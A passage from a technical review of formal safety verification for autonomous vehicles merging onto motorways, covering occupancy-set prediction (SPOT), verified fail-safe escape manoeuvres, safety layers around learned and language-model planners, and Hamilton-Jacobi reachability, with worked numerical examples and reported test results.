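The circle extends much too far in the direction of travel, because no ordinary car already going 25 m/s can accelerate at 8 m/s². A second model therefore follows the lane. The car may be anywhere across the lane's width, but engine power and a top speed limit how far it can travel along the lane. In the 2020 default settings, a car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² until it reaches 7 m/s. Above that speed, the limit falls in inverse proportion to speed, reaching 2.2 m/s² at 25 m/s.

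Distance along a lane depends on the path the driver takes. Althoff, Heß and Gambert, in *Road Occupancy Prediction of Traffic Participants*, measured it along the middle of the lane. This can make the predicted set too small, because a driver who cuts the corners gets further. Althoff and Magdici corrected this by measuring along the inner edge of each bend and jumping straight to the other edge where the bend changes direction. No car can follow this path, but it is no longer than any path a car can follow, so the computed reach is never too small.

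Each model contains everything a real car can do, so their overlap does too. SPOT uses this overlap as the occupancy set because computing the set directly from one complete model would take too long. The table shows how far the centre of a car travelling at 25 m/s could have moved along a straight lane, first with the circle alone and then with both models. The last column applies these figures to a merge in which all three cars are 4.8 metres long and the lead and rear cars are both travelling at 25 m/s. It gives the gap needed now, from the rear car's front bumper to the lead car's rear bumper, for the autonomous car to fit between the other two cars' occupancy sets when it enters the lane.

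| Time from now | Circle alone | Both models | Gap needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 21 to 29 m | 21 to 26 m | 10 m |
| 2 seconds | 34 to 66 m | 34 to 54 m | 25 m |
| 3 seconds | 39 to 111 m | 39 to 84 m | 50 m |

The gap has to be this large because the reachable sets include the case where the lead driver brakes fully while the rear driver accelerates fully. An autonomous car that can enter the lane within one second can use a far smaller gap than one that needs three. The figures cover only the space needed to fit into the lane, and the car also needs a safe distance to the lead car after merging.

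### What the traffic rules remove

The circle and the lane model allow movements that are possible but illegal. SPOT uses rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to exclude many of these, including reversing, leaving the road and moving into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. It still allows drivers to change to another lane in the same direction and, in its default settings, to exceed the speed limit by up to 20 percent.

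The rule against reversing matters in slow traffic. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 6.25 metres. Its circle for three seconds ahead extends 6 metres behind its present position, and the rule removes the part of the circle short of the stopping point.

Another rule removes part of the road around the autonomous car. Without it, any car in a neighbouring lane could swerve into the autonomous car within the horizon, and the autonomous car could never prove that driving beside another car is safe. The Convention requires drivers to keep a sufficient distance, and German law forbids changing lanes in a way that endangers those behind. SPOT therefore assumes that nobody moves into the autonomous car's lane less than a safe distance ahead of it. Its formula for that distance is a simpler version of the RSS one, with equal braking for both cars and no acceleration during the reaction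 time. If the autonomous car is doing 33 m/s, the other car 27 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the distance is 32 metres. The program removes that stretch of the autonomous car's lane from the other car's set. Removing too long a stretch would hide real dangers, so the approximation has to err on the short side. The 2020 version also allows for a driver who legally moves in further ahead and then brakes hard, which brings the edge of the stretch closer.

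These rules help a merging car less than a car already on the motorway. While the autonomous car is in the acceleration lane, the distance rule keeps the reachable sets of cars in the target lane from extending over it. But those cars have the right of way, and no rule removes their own lane from their reachable sets. SPOT also has a priority rule, which forbids drivers to enter places where someone else has the right of way. At a ramp, this rule protects the motorway traffic from the merging car.

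### Drivers who break the rules

SPOT checks at every update whether each driver is still obeying the rules. If a driver breaks one, the program drops or loosens that rule for that car only. Suppose the speed limit is 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) and the program assumes that nobody drives faster than 33.3 m/s. If it then measures a car at 36 m/s, it raises the cap for that car to 38.8 m/s, which leaves a small margin so that the car does not immediately exceed the new cap. Once a car crosses into an oncoming lane, the program assumes that it may use oncoming lanes, and once a car leaves the road, that it may go anywhere. When a driver starts to cut in, the program predicts that car's motion in its new lane and no longer assumes that it will keep a safe distance there.

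Dropping a rule can only enlarge the set, and a plan that avoids the larger set also avoids the smaller one. Althoff and Magdici point out that methods that sample possible futures lack this property. A fresh sample under looser rules may miss dangerous futures that the old sample contained.

In practice, legal safety depends on other drivers following these particular rules, and people break rules without warning. If a driver suddenly swerves across a solid line, the autonomous car may already be in the gap with nowhere to go by the time the program drops that rule. Koschi and Althoff accept that a collision may then be unavoidable, and they suggest that the car should switch to making it less severe. They argue that a guarantee based on the law is still better than none, and that most methods based on probabilities offer no guarantee.

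Assuming that human drivers follow these rules is reasonable, mainly because the alternative is unworkable. An engineer can switch off any of the rules in advance, but the reachable sets then grow. With all of them off, a car in the next lane could reach the autonomous car's side in about 0.6 seconds, and no one could prove that driving beside another car was safe for longer than that. Human drivers also rely on others not to swerve into them.

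The guarantee's value still depends on how often drivers break the rules. Koschi and Althoff measured this on 13 March 2019, when a BMW 7 Series test car ran the prediction during four drives along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. Their figures cover 90,779 motor vehicles, probably counting the same car again at each planning step. The speed cap had to be raised in 0.21 percent of cases and the acceleration limit in 0.03 percent. The assumption that cars keep to the lanes open to them failed in 2.27 percent, and the assumption that they don't reverse failed in 2.01 percent. Most of the violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map rather than from drivers.

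These figures show how often a driver was already breaking a rule when the car took its measurement. The objection is about drivers who obey the rules at that moment and break one within the next three seconds, and the drives produced no data on how often that happens.

### Cars that block one another

So far each car's set does not account for the other human-driven cars, so it can include impossible futures, such as a fast car driving straight through the slow lorry in front of it. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* (Koschi and Althoff, 2017) describes a way to remove some of these. If two cars are in the same lane and cannot overtake, the one behind can never get past the rear bumper of the one in front. The method finds the furthest point the front car could reach, subtracts that car's length, and cuts off the rear car's set there.

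For example, suppose a car at 25 m/s is following one at 15 m/s, with 20 metres between their centres. If their reachable sets are computed separately, after three seconds the faster car could be up to 84 metres from its starting point, and the slower car up to 79 metres from that same point. Trimming limits the faster car to 74 metres. This frees up only about 5 metres for an autonomous car pulling out ahead of both, because the slower car's set still reaches 79 metres.

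In their tests, the benefit of trimming depended on the road's grip. One scenario had a stationary obstacle in the autonomous car's lane and two oncoming vehicles, a fast car behind a slow lorry. With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², trimming removed little more than the length of the lorry. With a limit of 2.5 m/s², which is typical of a snowy road, it removed much more, and the autonomous car could safely overtake the obstacle only when the program took the blocking into account.

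Where two lanes join, the program determines which car will be in front as soon as one car has certainly passed the merge point and the other can no longer get ahead of it, whatever either driver does. Until then, it trims neither car's reachable set. In a simulated merge of two cars at 14 and 10 m/s, the program determined the order within 2.3 seconds and trimmed the reachable set of the car behind.

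Trimming cannot open a gap between a lead car and a rear car, because it only applies when the rear car's set extends past the furthest point the lead car's rear bumper could reach, and the two sets then already overlap. It also does not rule out the combination that closes most gaps, in which the lead driver brakes and the rear driver accelerates. Koschi and Althoff do not use it on roads with several lanes in each direction, because drivers there can overtake. It therefore hardly helps a car merging onto a motorway.

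### Cars out of sight

A noise barrier, a bend or a lorry can hide the part of the motorway that matters most to a merging car. The guarantee then fails unless the computation includes cars that the sensors cannot see. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, deal with this by placing an imaginary car at the edge of the visible area. The method works as follows:

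1. Find every place where the boundary of the visible area crosses a lane.
2. Discard the crossings that cannot matter, such as those on lanes that lead away from the autonomous car or never meet its path. If a lane has several, keep only the nearest.
3. Put an imaginary car at each remaining crossing. Its speed can be anything from zero to slightly above the speed limit, and it can be anywhere across the width of the lane.
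4. Compute its occupancy set like that of any other car.

The single imaginary car covers every real car that could be hidden there, because any hidden car is farther away and has to cross the edge before it can reach the autonomous car.

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated an autonomous car turning from a side street into a main road at a T-junction, where a container hid the traffic until the car was about 2 metres from the lane. Without the imaginary car, the autonomous car kept going for 2.1 seconds, then saw another vehicle and braked as hard as it could, but too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With the imaginary car, it slowed down early and stopped to give way. When there was no real vehicle behind the container, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s, saw that the road was clear and went on.

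Slowing to 2.4 m/s is sensible at a town junction, but on a motorway ramp it would leave the car almost stationary at the end of the acceleration lane. With a limit of 100 km/h, an imaginary car can be doing 33 m/s. If the autonomous car can see only 60 metres back along the target lane, an imaginary car just out of view could be alongside in 1.8 seconds.

Some of this caution is avoidable. In another simulated scenario, a passing car briefly hid a lane that the autonomous car had already seen to be empty. The method still put an imaginary car there, because it kept no record of what the autonomous car had seen. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest adding such a record, which would rule out many of the imaginary cars without weakening the guarantee.

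### Finishing the computation in time

The sets are only useful if they are ready before the car has to act, even when the number of road users around it jumps from a few to over a hundred. A sampling method that runs out of time has to simulate fewer futures or ignore some road users, and either makes the car less safe. The program in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) starts with very rough sets and refines them for as long as it has time, which works because an over-approximation stays safe however crude it is.

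The roughest model limits only a car's top speed and lets it change speed and direction instantly. If the limit is 50 m/s, then 1.7 seconds from now the car must be inside a circle of radius 85 metres around its present position. If the autonomous car's plan stays out of that circle, the program doesn't need to check that car any further. Otherwise it adds the acceleration model and checks again, then does the same with the lane model if necessary. For most cars that are far away, the first check is enough.

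The program also reuses old results. A set computed a tenth of a second ago for a given moment is still valid now, because new measurements can only narrow down where the car might be. The program therefore only has to compute the newest interval, at the far end of the horizon. If a driver has just broken a rule, however, the old sets may be too small, and the program has to start again for that car.

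In two simulated scenarios with a horizon of 1.7 seconds, this approach was 7.9 times faster than the standard method at a city junction with three other cars, and 47.4 times faster for a lane change on a three-lane motorway with two other cars. The motorway check took 3 milliseconds in total. The car carries out a plan only if the program proves it safe before time runs out.

### Tests on recorded traffic and on the road

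The proofs do not show whether real drivers stay within the models. Althoff and Magdici tested this in 2016 using overhead camera recordings of 1,074 vehicles on a 0.6-kilometre stretch of a Los Angeles motorway, made on a June morning in 2005. They predicted each vehicle's reachable set two seconds ahead, and no vehicle left its set.

The result supports the method, but the test was mild. Althoff and Magdici used an acceleration limit of 10 m/s², more generous than the 8 m/s² in SPOT's later default settings, and a horizon shorter than the three seconds in the examples above. If these vehicles are typical, zero failures in 1,074 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one vehicle in 360. On a busy motorway, an autonomous car would meet 360 vehicles within a few hours.

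A set can also pass such a test by being needlessly large. To check for this, Althoff and Magdici compared their sets with a detailed simulation of a BMW 320i, including its suspension, tyres and wheel slip, and searched for the most extreme positions the simulated car could reach. The car came close to the borders of the sets in every time interval, so at least in that example the sets were not much larger than necessary. The simulation took about 10 hours, while computing the sets took a fraction of a second.

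Computing times have fallen. In 2016 the prediction took just under 200 milliseconds for one car with a three-second horizon. In 2017 SPOT needed 12 to 25 milliseconds per car for the same horizon. On the BMW test car in 2019, a faster version needed 9.9 milliseconds on average for everything around the car, with a two-second horizon. The standard deviation was 12 milliseconds, mostly because other software was using the same processor.

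In the 2019 drives, the car predicted its surroundings live, but the authorities had not yet approved automated driving, so the researchers planned its path afterwards from the recordings. They found a collision-free path in all but a few of 29,818 planning steps. In one of the exceptions, the map did not show that an oncoming car had to give way, so that car's predicted set covered the autonomous car's lane. The map also had no lane for a cyclist alongside, so only the circle limited the cyclist's predicted positions. Better maps would have helped in both cases. The route had city streets and rural roads with several lanes, and the results do not report merges separately. The system placed imaginary cars only at the edges of a fixed rectangle around the car, so the drives did not test how it handles traffic hidden behind a lorry.

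More recent work tries to make the sets smaller by learning from data how drivers behave, but this gives up the guarantee. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates a driver's habits from the last few moments of driving. In simulation, 89 percent of its 1,500 sets were correct. All of them were correct for the first two time steps, but only 77 percent were by the tenth. Most of the errors came when the other car changed from one manoeuvre to another, which is also when a merging car most needs a correct prediction. The paper treats these errors as tolerable because the method updates its sets before the car reaches the later steps, but an update doesn't help a car that has already committed to a gap.

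*FloCOS* (2026), another learned method, counts a prediction as covering a car only if the car's whole outline stays inside the predicted area at every step up to the horizon. This is stricter than scoring each step separately, because a single miss counts as a failure. The paper reports coverage, set size and planning results separately. A single score could hide a poor method, because a very large set covers almost everything and a very small one is easy to drive around.

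## Keeping a verified escape manoeuvre at every moment

Occupancy sets grow so fast that few plans for the next five or six seconds can avoid all of them, so an autonomous car that had to prove its whole plan safe would often have no plan it could use. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff, 2018) requires the car to prove only that it can safely drive the next short piece of its plan and then carry out an escape manoeuvre, called the fail-safe trajectory. While the car drives that piece, it tries to prove the same for the next one.

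### The verification loop

The checking program sits between the planner and the controller, the software that turns a path into steering and pedal commands. In each cycle, it works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory several seconds long, usually by assuming that the other drivers do the most likely thing.
2. The program computes the occupancy sets of the other road users.
3. It keeps the first part of the trajectory and looks for a fail-safe trajectory that starts where this part ends, avoids every occupancy set and ends in a safe state, such as standing still where cars may stop.
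4. It computes how far the car could stray from the combined path because of sensor noise, outside disturbances and imperfect control, and adds this error to the area the car covers.
5. If that area never overlaps an occupancy set, the car drives the new first part and stores the new escape. Otherwise it carries on with the trajectory it verified last.

In symbols, step 5 requires

O_A(t) ∩ O_H(t) = ∅ for all t from 0 to T

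where O_A(t) is the area the autonomous car could cover at time t, O_H(t) is the union of everyone else's occupancy sets, and T is the end of the escape. Computing the error separately for each manoeuvre avoids a large fixed margin.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) developed the loop into a method for city traffic. In its experiments, the car used a new plan every 0.6 seconds. Suppose the car has just verified 0.6 seconds of a plan plus a five-second escape. While the car drives those 0.6 seconds, the program tries to verify the next plan. If verification succeeds, the car switches to the new plan and never starts the escape. If it fails, the car starts the escape and the program tries again in the next cycle. The car returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan is verified, so the passengers may notice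 only a moment's braking.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff propose keeping the verified escape manoeuvre in a redundant memory, so that the car can still carry it out if the planner or the computer running the checks fails.

### Why a few seconds of proof are enough

The safety proof uses induction over the cycles. In the first cycle the car is parked, and it stays parked if the program can't verify a plan. In any later cycle, the car starts on a verified trajectory. If the program verifies a new one, the car switches to it. Otherwise the car continues along the old one, including its escape manoeuvre. The old trajectory is still free because it was checked against occupancy sets that contain everywhere the other drivers could legally be until its end. In both cases the car is on a verified trajectory, so the same reasoning applies to the next cycle.

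This argument holds only if the car starts with a verified escape manoeuvre. If someone switches the system on while the car is following a lorry too closely, the car has no earlier manoeuvre to fall back on, and the first check may not find one.

The escape manoeuvre must also end in a state that stays safe. If the horizon ends with the car doing 25 m/s five metres behind a stationary lorry, the manoeuvre is collision-free up to that point, but the car is about to crash. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff call a state invariably safe if the car can avoid collisions indefinitely from there. The 2020 method ends every escape at a standstill in a designated area, for example in the rightmost lane well away from a junction. Pek and Althoff also accept a safe distance behind the car ahead, which matters on a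 motorway, where stopping in the lane is a poor escape.

A shorter distance is enough if the next lane is free, because the autonomous car can then swerve instead of braking. Moving sideways by a distance d with a sideways acceleration a_y takes

t_s = √(2d / a_y) + δ

where δ is the reaction time of the steering. If the car ahead brakes at b_f and is still moving at the end of that time, the distance needed is

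(v_r − v_f) t_s + ½ b_f t_s²

where v_r is the speed of the autonomous car and v_f that of the car ahead. With a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s², swerving takes 1.6 seconds. At equal speeds the autonomous car needs about 10.5 metres, against 22 metres for braking in the earlier example at 25 m/s.

If the program can't compute the set of invariably safe states exactly, it has to underestimate the set, because the car may end an escape in any state the set contains. This is the opposite of the rule for occupancy sets, which the program has to overestimate.

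The guarantee still covers only legal safety. If a driver breaks a rule, the stored escape may lead into that driver's path, and the proof does not ensure that the program can find another escape.

### How the program finds the escape

Pek and Althoff let the escape manoeuvre branch off from the plan at the last moment when a safe one still exists, because designers usually want a safety system to step in as late as possible. The 2018 framework finds this moment by binary search. It tests the point halfway along the plan, then a later point if it finds an escape there and an earlier one if it doesn't. This works because a car that can escape from a later point can also escape from an earlier one, by first driving on to the later point. For a plan of 3.2 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, five tests are enough. If computing time runs out, the program uses the latest point where it has found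 an escape.

A gentle escape takes longer than a harsh one. From 25 m/s, a car stops in 6.3 seconds at 4 m/s² and in 3.1 seconds at 8 m/s². Orzechowski and colleagues, who use the same loop for hidden traffic, point out that a gentle escape therefore requires computing occupancy sets further ahead, and that these larger sets make a plan more likely to fail the check. When a plan fails, their planner shifts the intended acceleration step by step towards that of the stored escape until the check succeeds, so the car can slow down a little without starting the full escape.

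Pek and Althoff compute the escape by convex optimisation. In a convex problem, any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best one, so a solver can't get stuck on a worse one. Planning a car's path is not a convex problem. For example, passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may both be safe, while the average of the two paths hits it. Pek and Althoff therefore split the problem into two convex ones.

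The first covers movement along the lane. At each moment the occupancy sets leave a range of permitted positions,

s_min(t) ≤ s(t) ≤ s_max(t)

and the solver looks for the motion within this range that has the least acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Its cost function adds up w_a a² + w_j j² over the whole escape, where a is acceleration, j is jerk and the weights w set their importance. Further terms discourage hard braking without forbidding it.

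The second problem covers sideways movement. The car's speed at each moment is now known, which makes the equations linear. The program represents the car as three circles in a row and limits how far each may move to the left or right. It also limits steering to the grip that the first stage has left over:

|a_y| ≤ √(a_max² − a²)

With a total grip of 8 m/s², a car braking at 4.8 m/s² can still accelerate sideways at 6.4 m/s².

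The safe distance at the end of the escape depends on the square of the speed, but the solver accepts only linear limits. The program therefore replaces the curve with a series of straight lines that lie on or above it, so the distance it enforces may be slightly longer than necessary but is never too short.

The program first tests whether braking alone avoids every occupancy set and plans a swerve only if it does not. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues added a more general way to choose between manoeuvres. Their method computes everywhere the autonomous car could go, removes the occupied areas, and divides the rest into corridors, such as the space on either side of an obstacle. The solver tries the roomiest corridor first. Splitting the problem can miss an escape that closely combines braking and steering. A missed escape can make the car reject a safe plan, but not accept a dangerous one.

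### Commitment at a merge

While the autonomous car is on the acceleration lane, its escape is to brake and stop before the lane ends. Once it is in the target lane, its escape is to stay there at a safe distance behind the lead car. At some point between these two stages, the car can no longer abort the merge.

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, includes a method, developed with Pek, Werling and Althoff, for locating a manoeuvre's point of no return and point of guaranteed arrival. The point of no return is the last moment from which the car can get back to the safe state it came from. The point of guaranteed arrival is the moment from which it can certainly reach the safe state at the end of the manoeuvre. Between the two, the car depends on other drivers keeping to the assumed rules, and if one breaks a rule, it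 may be unable to reach either safe state.

In a simulated example, a car overtakes while another approaches in the oncoming lane. If it drives at up to 16.7 m/s, it passes the point of no return after about 0.7 seconds and reaches the point of guaranteed arrival after about 8.4 seconds. Raising the limit to 19.4 m/s shortens the time between these two points from 7.7 to 6.0 seconds. When the oncoming driver goes faster than the program assumed, only the slower plan ends in a collision.

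The same reasoning applies to a ramp. Suppose an autonomous car at 22 m/s needs four seconds to change lanes. If it abandons the lane change partway, it needs two seconds to swerve back and can then brake at 6 m/s². It covers 44 metres while swerving back and 40 metres while stopping, so it can't safely abandon the merge once it is less than 84 metres from the end of the acceleration lane. If it starts to merge 200 metres before the end, it can abandon the merge at any time. If it starts 100 metres before the end, it can do so only in the first 0.7 seconds, when it has barely begun to move across. For the other 3.3 seconds, its safety depends on the drivers in the target lane.

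Being able to turn back also lets the car start merges it can't yet prove it will finish. Instead of waiting for a gap large enough for the whole lane change, it can start moving across and commit later, when a smaller gap is enough. The check must show that the car could be out of the target lane again before the rear car arrives.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues show this with a lane change in city traffic, recorded with a BMW and checked afterwards. At the start, a car approaching in the target lane could have accelerated and hit the autonomous car, so the escape was to swerve back into the old lane. After 1.2 seconds the program could prove that the gap was large enough, and the car completed the lane change without using the escape. The escape relied on the driver behind in the old lane keeping a safe distance, as the law requires. On a ramp, it would rely on another merging car behind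 doing the same.

If no gap passes the check in time, the car brakes and stops at the end of the acceleration lane. The guarantee still holds, as long as engineers have marked the lane as a place where the car may stop and drivers behind keep their distance. But merging from a standstill requires a much larger gap. Accelerating at 3 m/s², the car needs 8.3 seconds and 104 metres in the target lane to reach 25 m/s. A rear car holding 25 m/s gains 104 metres on it in that time. With the 74 metres of safe distance from the earlier table, the rear car has to start almost 180 metres away, even if its driver does not accelerate. At a flow of 1,000 cars an hour, cars at that speed are 90 metres apart on average, so the wait could be long. None of the scenarios that these researchers describe in detail has a lane that ends.

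### Simulated, replayed and driven tests

The 2018 framework paper simulates an autonomous car on a motorway, travelling at 23 m/s behind a car travelling at 25 m/s. A third car is about 8 metres further along in another lane, travelling at 20 m/s. The planner assumes everyone holds their speed. In case the third car suddenly moves across, the program prepares an escape onto the hard shoulder that avoids all the occupancy sets for four seconds. The whole cycle took 16 milliseconds, including 11 to predict the other cars' movements. This shows the loop is fast enough, but the escape depends on a free shoulder. A car that has just merged would have to use what is left of the acceleration lane.

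The researchers recorded the 2020 study's two main scenarios in real city traffic with a BMW 7 Series. They ran the loop on the recordings afterwards, so the other road users could not react to what the autonomous car did. A cycle took 177 milliseconds on average.

In the first scenario, the car turns left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. From 2.4 seconds on, the program could not verify the turn, because the car might have had to wait for a cyclist while in the path of an oncoming vehicle. The car followed its escape manoeuvre and stopped before the junction. At 5.4 seconds, once the cyclist had passed, the program verified a new plan and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic.

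In the second test, a pedestrian looking at a phone stepped into the road. The program could not verify the next three plans, so the car slowed down along the escape manoeuvre it had already stored. The researchers had relaxed the rule against jaywalking for this pedestrian beforehand, so the test shows that the loop can deal with a rule-breaker the system anticipates, but not that it can recognise a rule-breaker itself.

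They repeated both scenarios with a planner that ignored other traffic, to represent a learning system that has not yet learned to avoid collisions. The car still avoided every collision. At the junction it approached more aggressively and braked at up to 6 m/s², but it stood still for less than two seconds. With the pedestrian, it kept switching between the plan and the escape, and averaged 6.36 m/s, compared with 6.09 m/s with the normal planner. The bad planner made the ride rougher but not unsafe, and in these two cases not much slower.

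Pek and Althoff drove a real BMW in 127 test runs without a collision, using foam dummies and simulated vehicles as obstacles. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and steered from side to side towards a foam car, and the BMW stopped in front of it. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². The prediction limited other cars' acceleration and braking to 5 m/s², which is lower than SPOT's default of 8 m/s².

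They also replayed one of the drives between Unterschleißheim and Munich from March 2019 to see how often the loop would have interfered with a human driver, treating the driver's steering and pedal inputs as the plan. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed (1.64 percent), the worst result of the four drives. They reviewed the failures by hand and judged about half of them justified. In most of those, the driver was too close to the car ahead or the sensor data were very uncertain.

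The other half were false alarms. Most arose because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules, and about a quarter because the solver failed to find an escape that existed. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 percent. Merging would probably cause more interventions than this route did, since the driver had the right of way for most of it.

### Learned planners inside the loop

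The induction argument holds however the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that only the safety layer needs certification and that engineers can change the planner freely. Their prototype has a few thousand lines of code, few enough to check formally. The argument does not cover the car's perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and the detection software is usually a neural network too.

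*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) applies a similar check to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The learner chooses between moving left, moving right and going straight on. For each choice, the safety layer plans a trajectory, adds full braking at the end and compares the result with the occupancy sets. It removes the unsafe choices, and the learner picks from the rest. If none is left, the car stays in its lane under a cruise control proven to keep a safe distance. The paper also shows mathematically that removing choices this way leaves the learning objective unchanged.

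The learner was trained and tested on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways, taking the place of one car deleted from each scene. Learners with the safety layer converged faster than those without it and caused no collisions in training or testing. Collisions they did not cause were still possible, because the recorded cars do not react and could drive into the autonomous car from behind. In this system the car can't abandon a lane change once it has begun, so the check has to cover the whole manoeuvre in advance.

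Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the approach to city lane changes and junctions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. Choosing from a short list of manoeuvres can limit a learner, because the best one may lie between two on the list. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff let the learner propose any trajectory and replace an unsafe one with the closest safe one. They report that this did not impair the learner's performance on recorded motorway traffic. They also note that penalising a learner for collisions, a common alternative, can make them rarer but can't rule them out.

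*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the check to driving actions suggested by a large language model. The program describes the traffic in words, the model returns three ranked actions, and the program tests them in order until one passes. In one example, the model was told to drive faster and ranked accelerating into the right lane first. The program found that this left the car nowhere safe to go after 2.4 seconds, and it accepted only the third suggestion, to slow down and stay in lane.

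The SanDRA paper uses a motorway simulator to compare its system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without such a check. It tests SanDRA both with a single most likely prediction for each car and with occupancy sets. Each figure below is the share of 30 six-second runs that ended without a collision.

| Traffic | DiLu | SanDRA, most likely prediction | SanDRA, occupancy sets |
|---|---|---|---|
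| Four lanes, lighter | 93.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Four lanes, denser | 53.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Five lanes, denser | 76.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

The middle column shows that how well a check works depends on its prediction. With occupancy sets, the car used its emergency action in 4 to 8 percent of time steps and covered 2 to 16 percent less distance than DiLu did in the runs it completed. When Lin and colleagues also required the car to obey German traffic rules, including the safe distance, emergency braking rose to about 26 percent of time steps, mainly because the simulator often started the car too close to the one in front, so it had no verified start.

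These results are weaker evidence than the row of hundreds suggests. The runs with occupancy sets total nine minutes of driving, and the simulated drivers follow a standard formula rather than behaving erratically. The simulator also had no planned escapes, so the emergency action was just harder braking. The check itself accepts an action if the computed set of places the autonomous car could reach never becomes empty. That set is an over-approximation, which is safe for predicting other cars' positions but not for the car's own options, because it may include places the car can't reach. To rule this out, the check would need a concrete trajectory with an escape attached.

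The language model's response time is a further obstacle. The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, while the language model, GPT-4o, took 5.56 seconds to answer. A much smaller model running on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. The simulated car made a decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulation must have waited for the answers. On a real motorway, a car that relied on GPT-4o would have started its escape long before the next answer arrived.

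## Treating the human driver as a worst-case opponent

A program that relies on escape manoeuvres has to find a new one in every cycle while the car is driving. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the equation it solves, does most of the computation before the drive. For every situation two cars can be in, it determines whether the autonomous car could still avoid a collision, by how much, and with which action.

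The worst-case analysis treats the encounter as a game in which the human-driven car steers and accelerates towards a collision and the autonomous car tries to avoid it. Hardly any drivers behave like this, but a car that can escape a driver who is trying to hit it can also escape a careless one, provided the other car has no more power or grip than the analysis assumes.

### Two cars as one system

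A collision depends on where the cars are relative to each other, not on where they are on the map. Leung and colleagues describe the autonomous car with six numbers: two for position, and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. The human-driven car needs four: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Measuring its position and heading from the autonomous car turns six of these ten numbers into three, which leaves a state z with seven. The equation of motion for the pair is

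ż = f(z, u_A, u_H)

where u_A stands for the autonomous car's steering and pedals and u_H for the human driver's. Every number saved matters, because the computing time multiplies with each extra one.

### The value function

Let g(z) be the gap between the outlines of the two cars in metres, counted as negative when they overlap. What matters in an encounter is the smallest gap that occurs before the horizon ends. The autonomous car tries to make that smallest gap large, and the human-driven car tries to make it small. The value function is the result when both do as well as they can:

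V(τ, z) = min over γ, max over u_A, min over 0 ≤ s ≤ τ of g(z(s))

Here τ is the time left on the horizon, and γ is the human-driven car's strategy, as in the definition of the backward reachable set. That set now consists of the states whose value is zero or less:

B(τ) = { z : V(τ, z) ≤ 0 }

The value says more than the set does, because it also measures how close a safe situation is to becoming unsafe.

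A case with only two state variables shows how this works. Suppose the autonomous car is closing on a lead car in the same lane. The gap is x and the closing speed is w. The autonomous car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead car at no more than 6 m/s². In the worst case both brake fully, so the closing speed falls by 2 m/s every second and the gap shrinks by w²/4 before the closing speed reaches zero. As long as the horizon is long enough for this and neither car stops first,

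V = x − w²/4

At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the value is 6 metres for a gap of 10 metres and −1 metre for a gap of 3 metres. The negative value means that the lead driver can force a collision by braking hard.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Most pairs of cars have no such formula, and a solver has to build up the value function backwards from the end of the horizon. With no time left, the value is simply the present gap. Each step then adds a short time dt to the horizon:

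V(τ + dt, z) = min{ g(z), max over u_A, min over u_H of V(τ, z + f dt) }

The solver takes the state that the cars would reach after dt if both acted as well as possible and looks up the value it has already computed there. If the present gap is smaller, it keeps the gap instead. As dt shrinks to zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, here in the form that Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use in *ConDR*:

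max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g } = 0, with V(0, z) = g(z)

H = max over u_A, min over u_H of ∇V · f(z, u_A, u_H)

The terms have the following meanings:

- ∇V is the list of slopes of the value function, one for each state variable. It shows how much the value changes if, for example, the gap grows by a metre.
- ∇V · f multiplies each slope by the speed at which that variable is changing and adds up the results, which gives the rate at which the value changes as the cars move.
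- H, the Hamiltonian, is that rate when both cars act as well as they can. Because the minimum comes after the maximum, the human driver chooses with knowledge of the autonomous car's action.
- ∂V/∂τ is the change in the value as the horizon gets longer. It equals H wherever the smallest gap still lies in the future.
- V − g is never positive, because the smallest gap can't be larger than the present one.

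The outer maximum is zero when neither expression is positive and at least one of them is zero.

The lead-car formula satisfies the equation. Its slope is 1 with respect to the gap and −w/2 with respect to the closing speed. The gap changes at a rate of −w, and when both cars brake fully the closing speed changes at a rate of −2, so H = −w + (−w/2)(−2) = 0. The value doesn't change as the horizon gets longer, so ∂V/∂τ is also zero.

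### Storing the solution

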